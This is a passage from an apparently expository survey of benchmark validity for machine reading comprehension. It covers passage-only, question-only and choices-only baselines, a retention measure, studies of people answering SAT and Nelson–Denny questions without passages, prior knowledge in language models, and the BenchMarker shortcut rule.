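On CBT's verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better with a nonsense passage than with the real one. This isn't very surprising for prepositions, since the rest of the sentence often determines which one is missing. More surprisingly, on Who-did-What the network picked the right name more than half the time without being given the question. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people, because Who-did-What leaves real names in place. They considered the CNN test the best designed of the fill-in-the-blank benchmarks and called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

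SQuAD's question-only score of 4.0% is low largely because the network had to answer by selecting words from a passage, and the passage was gibberish. A network that could write its own answers might have answered some of the questions from memory.

Kaushik and Lipton also cut CBT's passages down to their last sentence. Accuracy hardly changed for names (22.8%, against 22.6% with all 20 sentences), rose from 34.1% to 37.9% for prepositions, and fell from 48.8% to 45.0% for verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% for common nouns. They conclude that only the last sentence is needed for comparable accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because the network in this experiment made little use of the first 19 sentences even when it had them, so removing them would not change its accuracy much. With the whole passage, it got 22.6% on names, while the gated attention reader got 74.9%.

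The same problem affects the bAbI results. The passage-only network got at least half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. On eight tasks, one of the partial runs came within ten points of the full score or beat it:

| bAbI task | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 7 | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 13 | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 16 | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17 | 57 | 48 | 48 |
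| 18 | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 19 | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Tasks 7, 13, 18 and 20 are faulty, because the network does well on them with the full input and nearly as well with part of it missing. The network also loses little on tasks 3, 16, 17 and 19 when part of the input is missing, but it does badly on those even with the full input, so we can't infer much about the tasks from the small loss.

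Task 3 is the extreme case, where the network scores 60% with the passage alone and 39% with the passage and question together. Adding the right question can't make a puzzle harder to solve, because a solver is free to ignore it. So the 39% must reflect a failure to train the network properly. This network didn't learn to use the questions in task 3, but the comparison doesn't show that they are useless. Before trusting a partial-input result, it is worth checking that the full model scores close to the best reported result.

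### Measuring how much survives

The raw scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, because guessing earns more on some than on others. *Retention* corrects for this. It is the share of a system's above-chance performance that it keeps after its input is damaged:

R = 100(s − c) / (f − c)

Here s is the score with damaged input, f is the score with full input and c is the chance score, all in percent. An R of 0 means the system scores no better than chance with damaged input, and an R of 100 means the damage did not change the score.

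For the passage-only runs, the calculation goes as follows:

- *Who-did-What.* With 3.5 candidates on average, chance is about 100/3.5 = 28.6. So R = 100(52.2 − 28.6)/(67.0 − 28.6), or about 61.
- *CNN.* An article has 26 candidate names on average, so chance is about 3.8 and R = 100(38.3 − 3.8)/(77.8 − 3.8), or about 47.
- *SQuAD.* There are so many possible spans that chance is close to zero. Using F1, R = 100 × 14.8/79.1, or about 19.

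The choice of c can change these figures a lot. Dividing 100 by the average number of candidates underestimates chance when the number varies between questions. If half of the Who-did-What questions had two candidates and half had five, the average would still be 3.5, but a guesser would score 35% and R would fall from 61 to 54.

For CNN, always choosing the name that occurs most often in the article is a better baseline than blind guessing. The test's makers reported that this name is the correct answer about 30% of the time. The passage-only network scored 38.3%, only about eight points higher, so most of its apparent skill could come from counting names.

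The choice of full model also matters. On CBT names, where chance is 10%, question-only retention is 76 for the memory network and 63 for the gated attention reader. The gated attention reader has a much higher question-only score (50.6% against 29.1%), but its retention is lower because its full score is higher by an even larger margin. On bAbI task 3, R is above 100 for any value of c below 39. It is therefore best to report s, f and c alongside R.

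High retention shows that a benchmark can be passed without the full input, but not that any particular system passes it that way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows only that a cue exists. A system that reads both the question and the article in Who-did-What may get most of the same answers right for good reasons. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the full model's input and see how its answers change, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) does.

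For someone judging the benchmark, though, the cue is a problem simply because it exists. If one system gets 52% without the question and another gets 67% with it, as many as 52 points of the second score could have required no reading of the question. Kaushik and Lipton make a related complaint about new network designs, many of which are supposed to work by matching the question to the passage better. Without partial-input scores, nobody can tell whether an improvement comes from better matching or from better guessing based on the passage. They recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark or a new result on one include these scores, but they worry that researchers have an incentive not to, since an unflattering baseline may make a paper harder to publish.

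### People who take reading exams without the passages

Education researchers ran this test on people decades earlier. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission exam, with the passages removed. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension".

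Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, disagreed. According to Katz and colleagues' reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Freedle and Kostin tried to predict each question's difficulty from 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. The passage features explained much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin took this as evidence that the test did measure how well people understood the passages.

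These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Features of a passage can affect how hard a question is for people who have read it, even if people who haven't read it can still get many marks. The regression also favoured passage features. It added predictors step by step from the two groups, and there were more than twice as many passage features, so that group had more chances to contain one that fitted.

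In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, Powers and Wilson (1993) studied how people answer reading questions without the passage. They gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions for the revised SAT, without the passages, then asked the students what they had done. The most common strategies, which also worked best, were to choose answers that were consistent with the other questions and to work out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and answers.

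Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who took the test with the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Since the students without passages were chosen for their verbal ability, the comparison probably understates how much the passages help.

Powers and Wilson's finding offers test-makers a partial defence. Reconstructing a missing passage from ten questions about it takes some reading skill, and Powers and Wilson treat this as closer to what the exam is meant to measure than the other ways of answering without the passage. But it is a different skill from understanding the passage. Criticism also continued after the exam was revised. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, gave people two forms of the revised exam with and without the passages, and classed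 more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

Psychologists have found the same thing in tests used to diagnose reading disorders. *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2006 study in which Keenan and Betjemann gave people the Gray Oral Reading Test without its passages. People beat chance on 56 of the 65 questions. Those 56 questions also failed to detect reading disorders, because children with a disorder did as well on them as other children and did worse only on the other nine.

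In 2010, Coleman and colleagues gave 253 ordinary college students the Nelson–Denny test without the passages. The students got 44% to 47% of the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They did better on science (47% to 57%) than on the humanities (31% to 37%), as one would expect if they were using what they had learned in school.

Ready and colleagues then gave the same test to 115 undergraduates whose verbal skills they had measured separately. Those with very high verbal comprehension scores got 47% to 50% of the questions right without the passages, and those with average or lower scores got 34% to 37%. The council that runs the American law school admissions exam uses the Nelson–Denny to help decide who gets extra time, so a knowledgeable student with a reading disorder could score well enough for the disorder to go unnoticed.

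Some test-makers have responded by rewriting their questions. The fifth edition of the Gray test, from 2012, includes questions revised so that people need the passage to answer them.

People who are better at answering questions without the passage also tend to have larger vocabularies, more general knowledge and better reading skills. An exam that can be partly answered this way may therefore still rank applicants in roughly the right order. Assuming the same about language models would be risky, because they know far more than any student and may not read correspondingly well.

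### What a missing passage shows about a language model

Kaushik and Lipton trained their networks on the benchmark's own training items, so when a network succeeded without the passage, it was fair to attribute that success to a flaw in the benchmark. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of web text before anyone tests them. If such a model answers correctly without the passage, it may have used a cue in the wording, drawn on a fact from its training data, or been trained on the test item itself.

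Researchers also usually skip the retraining and leave the passage out of the prompt when they ask the question. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) show in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* that the wording of that prompt can make a big difference. They asked four small OLMo models questions from six benchmarks without the passages. The models had up to 13 billion parameters, and OLMo's training data is public.

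| Benchmark | Right answers without the passage (%), lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.4–5.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52.1–56.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 2.1–12.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 36.4–61.4 |
| WikiWhy (causes and effects) | 0–3.4 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 2.8–9.3 |

SQuAD 2.0 seems ten times easier than SQuAD 1.1 to answer without the passage, even though they share many questions, probably because the prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" if a question had no answer. That reply is correct for many SQuAD 2.0 questions, and a model with no passage will often give it. The same instruction helps explain why three of the four models did worse than a coin toss on BoolQ.

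The low scores on SQuAD 1.1 reflect the wording of the questions as well as gaps in the models' knowledge. Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at a paragraph, so many of them make little sense without it. "Which governing bodies have veto power?" doesn't mention the European Union, so even a model that can answer questions about the EU can't identify the subject.

Larger and newer models have been tested on longer documents. For *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about United Nations reports in six languages and gave them to 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average accuracy was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. With four options, chance was 0.25, so retention was 100(0.31 − 0.25)/(0.73 − 0.25) = 12.5.

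The questions the models could still answer were about well-known public facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria. The models gave wrong answers about details specific to one report. When asked when a certain strategic guidance initiative began, one model chose 2030 instead of the correct answer, 2016, apparently because of the UN's famous 2030 Agenda.

This is good evidence that the models needed the documents. But 0.31 is an average over 12 models, and those with the most background knowledge may have scored much higher. A model can also need a document without understanding much of it. In another task from the same benchmark, models had to choose which sentence was missing from a paragraph. GPT-5 got 31% on this task, compared with 80% on the ordinary questions. Li and colleagues found that models tended to choose sentences that repeated names and years from nearby text, even when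 those sentences didn't fit the argument.

### Prior knowledge when the passage is present

A model can also draw on prior knowledge when it is given the passage, which is the main subject of Wu and colleagues' study. Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles, so they collected later versions of the passages in the six benchmarks and measured how similar each was in meaning to the article in a model's training data. They dropped every question that the model could answer without a passage, then checked whether its accuracy on the rest depended on that similarity.

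Accuracy fell for all eight models tested as the passage became less similar to the version they had trained on. OLMo 2 7B answered 71.1% of BoolQ questions correctly when the similarity was 0.9 to 1, and 12.5% when it was 0.1 to 0.2. The decline was much gentler on HotpotQA.

The 12.5% is far below chance for yes/no questions because Wu and colleagues had removed the questions that the model got right without a passage. The model's original answer was wrong on every question that remained, so it would score zero if it ignored the passage and repeated that answer. The figure is therefore better read as how often the passage led the model to the right answer than as a comparison with chance.

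Heavily edited passages might also have lost the information that the question asks about. For the span questions, Wu and colleagues checked that the answer was still in the text. For BoolQ they removed only very short passages, which is a weak safeguard. They also had people answer samples of the questions from four of the benchmarks, and their accuracy didn't consistently fall as the passages drifted from the originals. That makes missing information a less likely explanation, though it would be good to repeat the study with stronger models, because Wu and colleagues could use only models whose training data is public.

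If the result holds up, withholding the passage underestimates how much prior knowledge contributes. A model that can't produce an answer from memory may still find it more easily in a text it has partly memorized.

### Ways to remove prior knowledge

The simplest remedy, used by Wu and colleagues, is to discard every question a model can answer without the passage. This has to be done separately for each model, so two models are tested on different sets of questions. It also leaves in passages that the model has partly memorized.

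Another approach is to use texts that the model can't have seen. Test-makers can use texts published after the model was trained, or have new ones invented. NeoQA, a 2025 benchmark by Glockner and colleagues, asks about generated news events. NoCha, by Karpinska and colleagues, consists of true and false claims about recently published novels. At first, models can't answer by remembering these texts, but later models may train on them once they are online. New texts also don't prevent good guesses, because invented stories follow familiar patterns. A model that has never seen a story about a boy with a silent piggy bank can still probably guess that the bank is empty.

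Test-makers can also keep an existing text and replace words in it, as Hermann and colleagues did when they replaced names with codes in the CNN test. In the passage "Einstein was born in 1879," replacing "Einstein" with a code prevents the model from using information about Einstein from its training, while replacing "1879" with "1921" makes that information lead to the wrong answer.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) studied the second situation in *Harnessing the Unseen*. For each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 300 questions that the model always answered the same way from memory. They then supplied a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it, surrounded by varying amounts of irrelevant text. Both models followed the passage less often when it contradicted their remembered answer. This gap grew with the amount of irrelevant text, to up to ten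 points for Llama.

Fu and colleagues review earlier research, which is divided on whether models generally favour the passage or their memory. When the passage contradicts a model's memory, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. A model that replies "1879" may have misread the text, or it may have read it correctly but treated it as mistaken. Codes and invented names avoid this ambiguity, so they are better for testing reading.

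The last remedy changes the model instead of the text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each entity kept the same placeholder within a document but got a new one in the next, so the models could learn how language works but not much about any particular entity. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained an identical set of models on the original text. They then trained both sets further on each benchmark.

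The "knowledgeless" models' factual recall was close to random without a passage, but they did better than the ordinary models when given one. In the largest training run, accuracy on SQuAD was 56.7% for the knowledgeless model and 49.8% for its ordinary counterpart. On Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, the accuracies were 30.6% and 25.9%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that models without stored facts rely more on the evidence they are given. Some of the gain could instead come from the placeholders, which show what type of thing each name refers to. Labelling every person in the passage PERSON helps with a "who" question, and the early system of Hirschman and colleagues gained from the same kind of label. Control runs with random masking and shuffled names brought only small improvements, but those controls wouldn't supply the labels.

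The removal was also incomplete, because the program missed 10% to 13% of the names and did not remove dates or numbers. Common sense can also still help answer the questions, which may be acceptable, since a reader of the piggy bank story is supposed to know that coins rattle.

A pair of models like this is useful for judging a benchmark. If the ordinary model can answer a question without the passage and the knowledgeless one can't, the question probably depends on factual recall. If both can, the wording probably gives the answer away. But comparing them can't show how a commercial model arrives at its answers, because that model is already trained. Cohen and colleagues' largest models had three billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

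### Why a low score does not clear a benchmark

If models' scores on a benchmark drop sharply when the passage or the question is withheld, the benchmark may seem to require both. Kaushik and Lipton took such a drop as a sign that SQuAD was well made. Feng and colleagues cite that verdict as an example and argue that the drop doesn't show this.

They demonstrate this with SNLI, a test in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Feng and colleagues added a meaningless code word to each sentence, chosen so that the pair of code words gave away the answer:

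| Answer | Code word in premise + code word in hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D or E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B or E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F or E+B |

Each letter appears once in every row. A model that sees only the premise, and finds an A there, can't use it to predict the answer, because A goes equally well with all three answers. The same is true of a model that sees only the hypothesis. A model that sees both sentences can look up the pair of letters and get a perfect score without understanding either sentence. The test is therefore worthless as a measure of understanding, but neither partial-input baseline would detect the code.

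Real benchmarks don't contain code words, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the original SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right, compared with 88.3% for one that saw both sentences. When they also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the questions it had got wrong.

In one of these, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction". In the training data, children near cameras are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, since a person wouldn't think the word "camera" contradicts anything. The guess may be reasonable given how people behave in photographs, but the model made it without knowing what the premise said about the boy.

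SWAG, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, shows how this can go wrong. Its wrong options were selected using partial-input models and other simple classifiers, so that those models couldn't tell them from the right ones. BERT, which saw the full input, then solved the test easily. Selecting against weak models had done little more than make the test hard for those models.

The gap in the argument is especially important for SQuAD, because the shortcut that critics complain about is matching words between the question and the passage. A system given only one of them has nothing to match, so both of Kaushik and Lipton's partial runs would have scored badly on SQuAD even if word matching could answer every question in it.

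## Showing only the answer choices

In a multiple-choice test, the options can also give away the answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers show a system only the options, without the passage or question, and ask it to choose. The share of questions it gets right is its *choices-only accuracy*. With four options, random guessing would average 25%.

### How options leak the answer

Question writers leave several kinds of clues in the options. The examples here come from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) and from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026).

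- *An odd one out.* A science question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The engine is the right answer, and it is also the only thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen.
- *Length and detail.* One option is "a violent disturbance of the atmosphere with high winds", and another is "a large jet engine". Writers often take more care over the right answer, so the longer option is a good bet.
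- *Overlap.* The options are an abundance of fire, zero snow, a plethora of snow, and frogs falling from the sky. The right answer, a plethora of snow, shares "snow" with one wrong option and the idea of plenty with another.
- *An unusual number.* One model picked 1.5 from a list because it was the "messiest" value.
- *A set that reveals the question.* The options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The question is probably which of them is renewable, so the answer is trees.

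Recognizing that trees are the only renewable resource on a list takes some knowledge of resources, unlike noticing that one option is longer than the others. Researchers disagree about whether a model that uses such knowledge to choose an answer without seeing the question has exploited a flaw in the question or shown that it knows the subject.

### From a quality check to a finding about language models

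Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, checked questions they had generated automatically by showing models only the answer choices. In one set, a system had to pick the right dictionary definition of a word in a sentence, and the wrong options were mostly definitions of the word's other senses. They trained one small network to score each option on its wording alone, and another to compare the options and pick the one least like the rest.

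The first network did suspiciously well, and Richardson and Sabharwal traced part of the problem to wrong definitions taken from dictionary entries that had no example sentence. The right definitions all came from entries that did have one, and the network could evidently detect some difference between the two kinds of entry. Filtering out those wrong options improved the test.

A network like this learns the clues by training on thousands of items. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, instead gave four large language models 5 to 25 examples in the prompt. They showed the models only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description of an everyday scene continues). None of these benchmarks has a separate reading passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark,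 the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter would. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag.

They then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the test. They replaced all four options with the right answer, left them blank, or removed them, then asked the models for the correct letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could beat chance, and the models almost never did. This doesn't rule out that a model remembered the text of an answer without its letter, which would not help on this test but would let it recognise the answer in a normal list.

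The second explanation was that some options look right or wrong by themselves. The researchers showed the models each option separately and asked whether it was correct. A model scored 1/k if it accepted k options including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25, the same as guessing, if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they had been comparing the options.

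The third was that the models worked out the missing question. When the researchers told them to write a question first and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as before. In a sample of LLaMA-2's work on ARC, it wrote an answerable question and picked the right option in 43 cases. In 42% of those, its question had the same meaning as the real one. When it picked a wrong option, its question never matched.

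### Twelve newer models

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the experiment in 2025 with 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 fields. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. They prompted the models to use any strategy necessary.

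All 12 models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning helped more when models also had the question. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the full input (the figure in the paper's results section; its introduction gives 27), and in 15 of 36 with the options alone. The gains with the options alone were also modest. On ARC, GPT-5 Mini rose from 46.4% to 52.9% and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 43.3% to 44.4%. Having GPT-5 Mini reason for longer made little further difference.

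On SuperGPQA, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) did nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger think the models' scores with the question may come from clues in the options. But the questions are very hard, and removing a question barely lowers the score of a model that can't answer it anyway, as with some of the bAbI tasks. When the same models reasoned first, the gap between their scores with and without the question was noticeably wider.

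### What the models wrote

The written reasoning, or *trace*, offers some evidence of how the models chose. One researcher sorted 180 choices-only traces on ARC, from both right and wrong answers by three of the models. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Looks for an option that is true in itself | Living things "need energy to survive" |
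| Eliminating | Rejects options that are false in themselves | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding patterns | Names properties that options share | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses the question, then answers it | It must be about how to get reliable results |
| Shallow cues | Uses a feature unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

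They also labelled traces that didn't support the model's final answer, which were rare. Many traces used more than one strategy.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger regard only the shallow cues as a real problem, since the other four strategies use skills the questions are meant to test, or skills beyond those. On ARC, traces with shallow cues had about half the odds of ending in a right answer. No other strategy was significantly linked to success or failure on ARC, and no strategy was on MMLU. (The paper also says that inconsistent traces predicted failure on ARC, but the p-value in its table is 0.067.) So shallow cues don't seem to explain most of the models' success.

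In the traces where a model guessed the question, its guess on ARC matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model had picked the right option and 9% of the time when it hadn't. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

The figures would look similar whether the models worked out the question before choosing an answer or chose an answer first. A model that chooses trees because they are the odd one out, and then looks for a question with that answer, will probably find the right question too. The actual trace for that item is hard to classify. The model looks for an odd one out, finds two candidates (trees are renewable, aluminium is a metal), and prefers trees because questions about renewable resources are common. The researchers present this as a case of inferring the question. In another trace, a model also starts by looking for the odd one out, and picks a stem-and-leaf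 plot from a list of graphs largely because it is the least common kind, but the researchers present that as a sign of a flawed item.

A model might also have partly memorized the question during training. None of the guesses reproduced a question word for word, but the researchers say they can't rule out memorization.

A trace also may not describe how the model really chose. The researchers ran three checks. The models mostly kept their original answers when told to reason. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option a model had picked. When the researchers tampered with the options, for example by duplicating the right answer, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the change. These checks show that the traces fit the answers, but not that the reasoning produced them, and the researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

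They had better evidence for the car engine question because they tested the clue directly by editing the option. They replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer but belongs in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had picked the engine as the only non-kitchen item, now chose the glass bottle and got it wrong. This test covered only one question.

### A defect of the test or a skill

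Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat choices-only success as a defect of the multiple-choice format. Answering a question means producing a correct answer, while a multiple-choice test only requires a system to tell one correct answer from a few wrong ones, which can be much easier. To show how much easier, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

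| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Choices-only accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options. Its options reveal the answer more often than MMLU's do, probably because wrong answers written by a model read slightly differently from right answers written by an examiner. TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, had already been revised because Turner and Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out worked on many of its questions. The second version has just two options per question, so neither can be the odd one out, but the trained model still got 83%. Chandak and colleagues would drop the options and have a second model compare free-form answers with the answer key.

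Without training on the benchmark, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The trained score measures how much information the options contain, so it is the one to use when judging whether a test is sound. The untrained score measures how much of that information a model uses without practice on the benchmark, so it is the place to start when checking whether a particular model's score is inflated.

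Balepur, Desai and Rudinger reply to such critics that a model's success when shown only the answer choices isn't always a flaw. Students with partial knowledge also rule out false statements and guess what the examiner wants, and a model that does so is using knowledge the exam is supposed to measure. This is a reasonable defence of a science exam. If a model can pick "trees" only because it knows which resources are renewable, its success is evidence that it knows some science, even if the question was easier than its writer intended.

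Showing that a model can reason its way to the answer from the choices alone is a poor defence of a reading test. Suppose the story of Jack's piggy bank came with these options: there were no coins in it to rattle, it had lost its voice, it was asleep, pigs are quiet animals. A model could work out that the question is why the piggy bank made no sound, and choose the first option. That would take common sense and some ingenuity, but the model wouldn't have read the story. Powers and Wilson's defence of the SAT, that students reconstructed the missing passage, has the same weakness.

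### Having the question and using it

Choices-only accuracy also doesn't show what a model does when it has the question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, illustrate this with a thought experiment about teaching a person a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if part of each example is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown everything.

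Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on SNLI's pairs of premises and hypotheses. A version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, got 70% right from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They picked pairs that a weak model could already get right, from the hypothesis alone or by counting words and short phrases. They then rewrote each premise to change the right answer and left the hypothesis as it was. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she was on an ox in the Sahara, which implies it.

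A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and usually been wrong. RoBERTa, given both sentences, got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, and about 76% of another 300 from a related task. Its accuracy was 42% when the edit changed the answer from "neutral" to "entailment", although Srikanth and Rudinger write that it was consistently above 70%. They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model *might* be ignoring something but not that it is.

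Later work supports the warning more than the reassurance in the paper's title. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* covers more tasks and finds that models given the full input may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. For multiple choice, *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) compares how models rank on a set of ordinary questions and on an edited version designed to expose reliance on the options. The rankings didn't depend mainly on how well models could answer from the choices alone. This fits Hardt's view that rankings can stay reliable despite flaws that make absolute scores misleading. Chandak and colleagues also accept that a model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut when it can see the question.

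### BenchMarker's rule

*BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding faulty multiple-choice questions, turns the distinction between good and bad choices-only success into a rule. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and the toolkit takes a majority vote. It flags an item as having a shortcut if both of these hold:

1. The models pick the right option.
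2. The question they guess is not the real one.

GPT-5 judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. An approximate match is enough to clear an item if someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

The researchers illustrate the rule with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, which is the right answer. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, and guess that the question is "Which of these is a beverage?" The real question is about recycling, so the toolkit would flag the item. Another model might choose the can because the other three things are hard to dispose of, and guess that the question is about recycling. The toolkit would then clear the item, even though the can is still the only drink. Because the rule classifies the models' explanations, it can clear an item that has an obvious giveaway.

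The researchers applied it to as many as 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Solved from the options alone (%) | Flagged as a shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | 84 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52 | 23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 51 | 21 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| SAT (mathematics) | 38 | 21 |
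| SuperGPQA | 27 | 10 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22 | 20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 14 | 4 |
| QASC (school science) | 13 | 4 |
| All questions | 49 | 12 |

On these figures, about three-quarters of choices-only successes are harmless. There are reasons to doubt that.

The rule doesn't correct for luck. A model that guesses blindly will sometimes pick the right option, and it will rarely have guessed the question too, so the toolkit will flag the item. AQuA's problems have five options, so blind guessing would get 20% right. The models got 22% right, and the toolkit flagged 20% of the problems. Those flags are more likely to come from lucky guesses than from flaws in the algebra problems.

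TruthfulQA suggests an error in the other direction. Its rate drops from 83% to 6%, although its odd-one-out problem is well documented. When the toolkit separately checked for 19 kinds of bad writing, TruthfulQA was the only benchmark with widespread overlap clues, like the one in the "plethora of snow" example. The models could probably also guess many of its questions, and the shortcut rule clears an item when they can. They may have seen some of the questions before, since the toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, compared with 38% of ARC's. A model that remembers a question will appear to infer it, so the rule clears the item, though the toolkit's contamination check may catch it.

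The researchers also gave ten models the full questions. Average accuracy was 77% on both flagged and unflagged items, and removing the flagged ones left the models' ranking unchanged. If models were using the shortcuts that the flags were meant to mark, they would probably score higher on those items. Either the models don't use the shortcuts when they can see the question, or many items were flagged by chance. Before the researchers applied the second condition, however, models got 84.5% on items that they could solve from the options alone and 69% on the others. Some of that gap may exist because easy questions have easy options.

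To validate the shortcut rule, one researcher labelled 271 questions by hand. GPT-5's labels matched the researcher's 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A second researcher labelled 50 of the same questions and agreed with the first 84% of the time, so GPT-5 did about as well as a person. The researchers judged only whether the guessed question matched the real one. The results therefore show that GPT-5 can make that comparison reliably, but not that a mismatch indicates a shortcut.

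Anyone using the toolkit on a reading test would have to drop the second condition. The piggy bank item would pass under the current rule because a model can guess its question correctly. But if a test is supposed to require a passage, choices-only accuracy clearly above chance is a problem whether or not the models can guess the questions.

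## Reducing the text to word matching

Researchers have used two methods to measure how far word matching would get a system, which withholding the passage or the question can't show. They have built systems that do little except match words and counted how many questions these could answer. They have also damaged texts so badly that a capable system could do little except match words, and counted the questions it still answered correctly.

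### A question answered by rule

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, discuss a SQuAD question that seems to take some thought: "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches. A later sentence lists examples with years in brackets: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A reader has to connect the two sentences to see that the years are building dates. A rule with two steps gets the answer without doing so:

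1. *Find the type of answer.* "When" calls for a time, which leaves three candidates.
2. *Pick the candidate nearest the question's other words.* None of the three words before 1677–1683 is in the question, and the same goes for 1677–1696. All three words before 1688–1692 are.

The rule works less well on another SQuAD question, "On what date was the record low temperature in Fresno?" The passage gives July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low. Both dates appear near words from the question, so a system has to work out which date belongs to which record.

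Weissenborn and colleagues turned the rule into a small neural network. For every span s of up to ten words, it computes

g(s) = g_type(s) + g_context(s)

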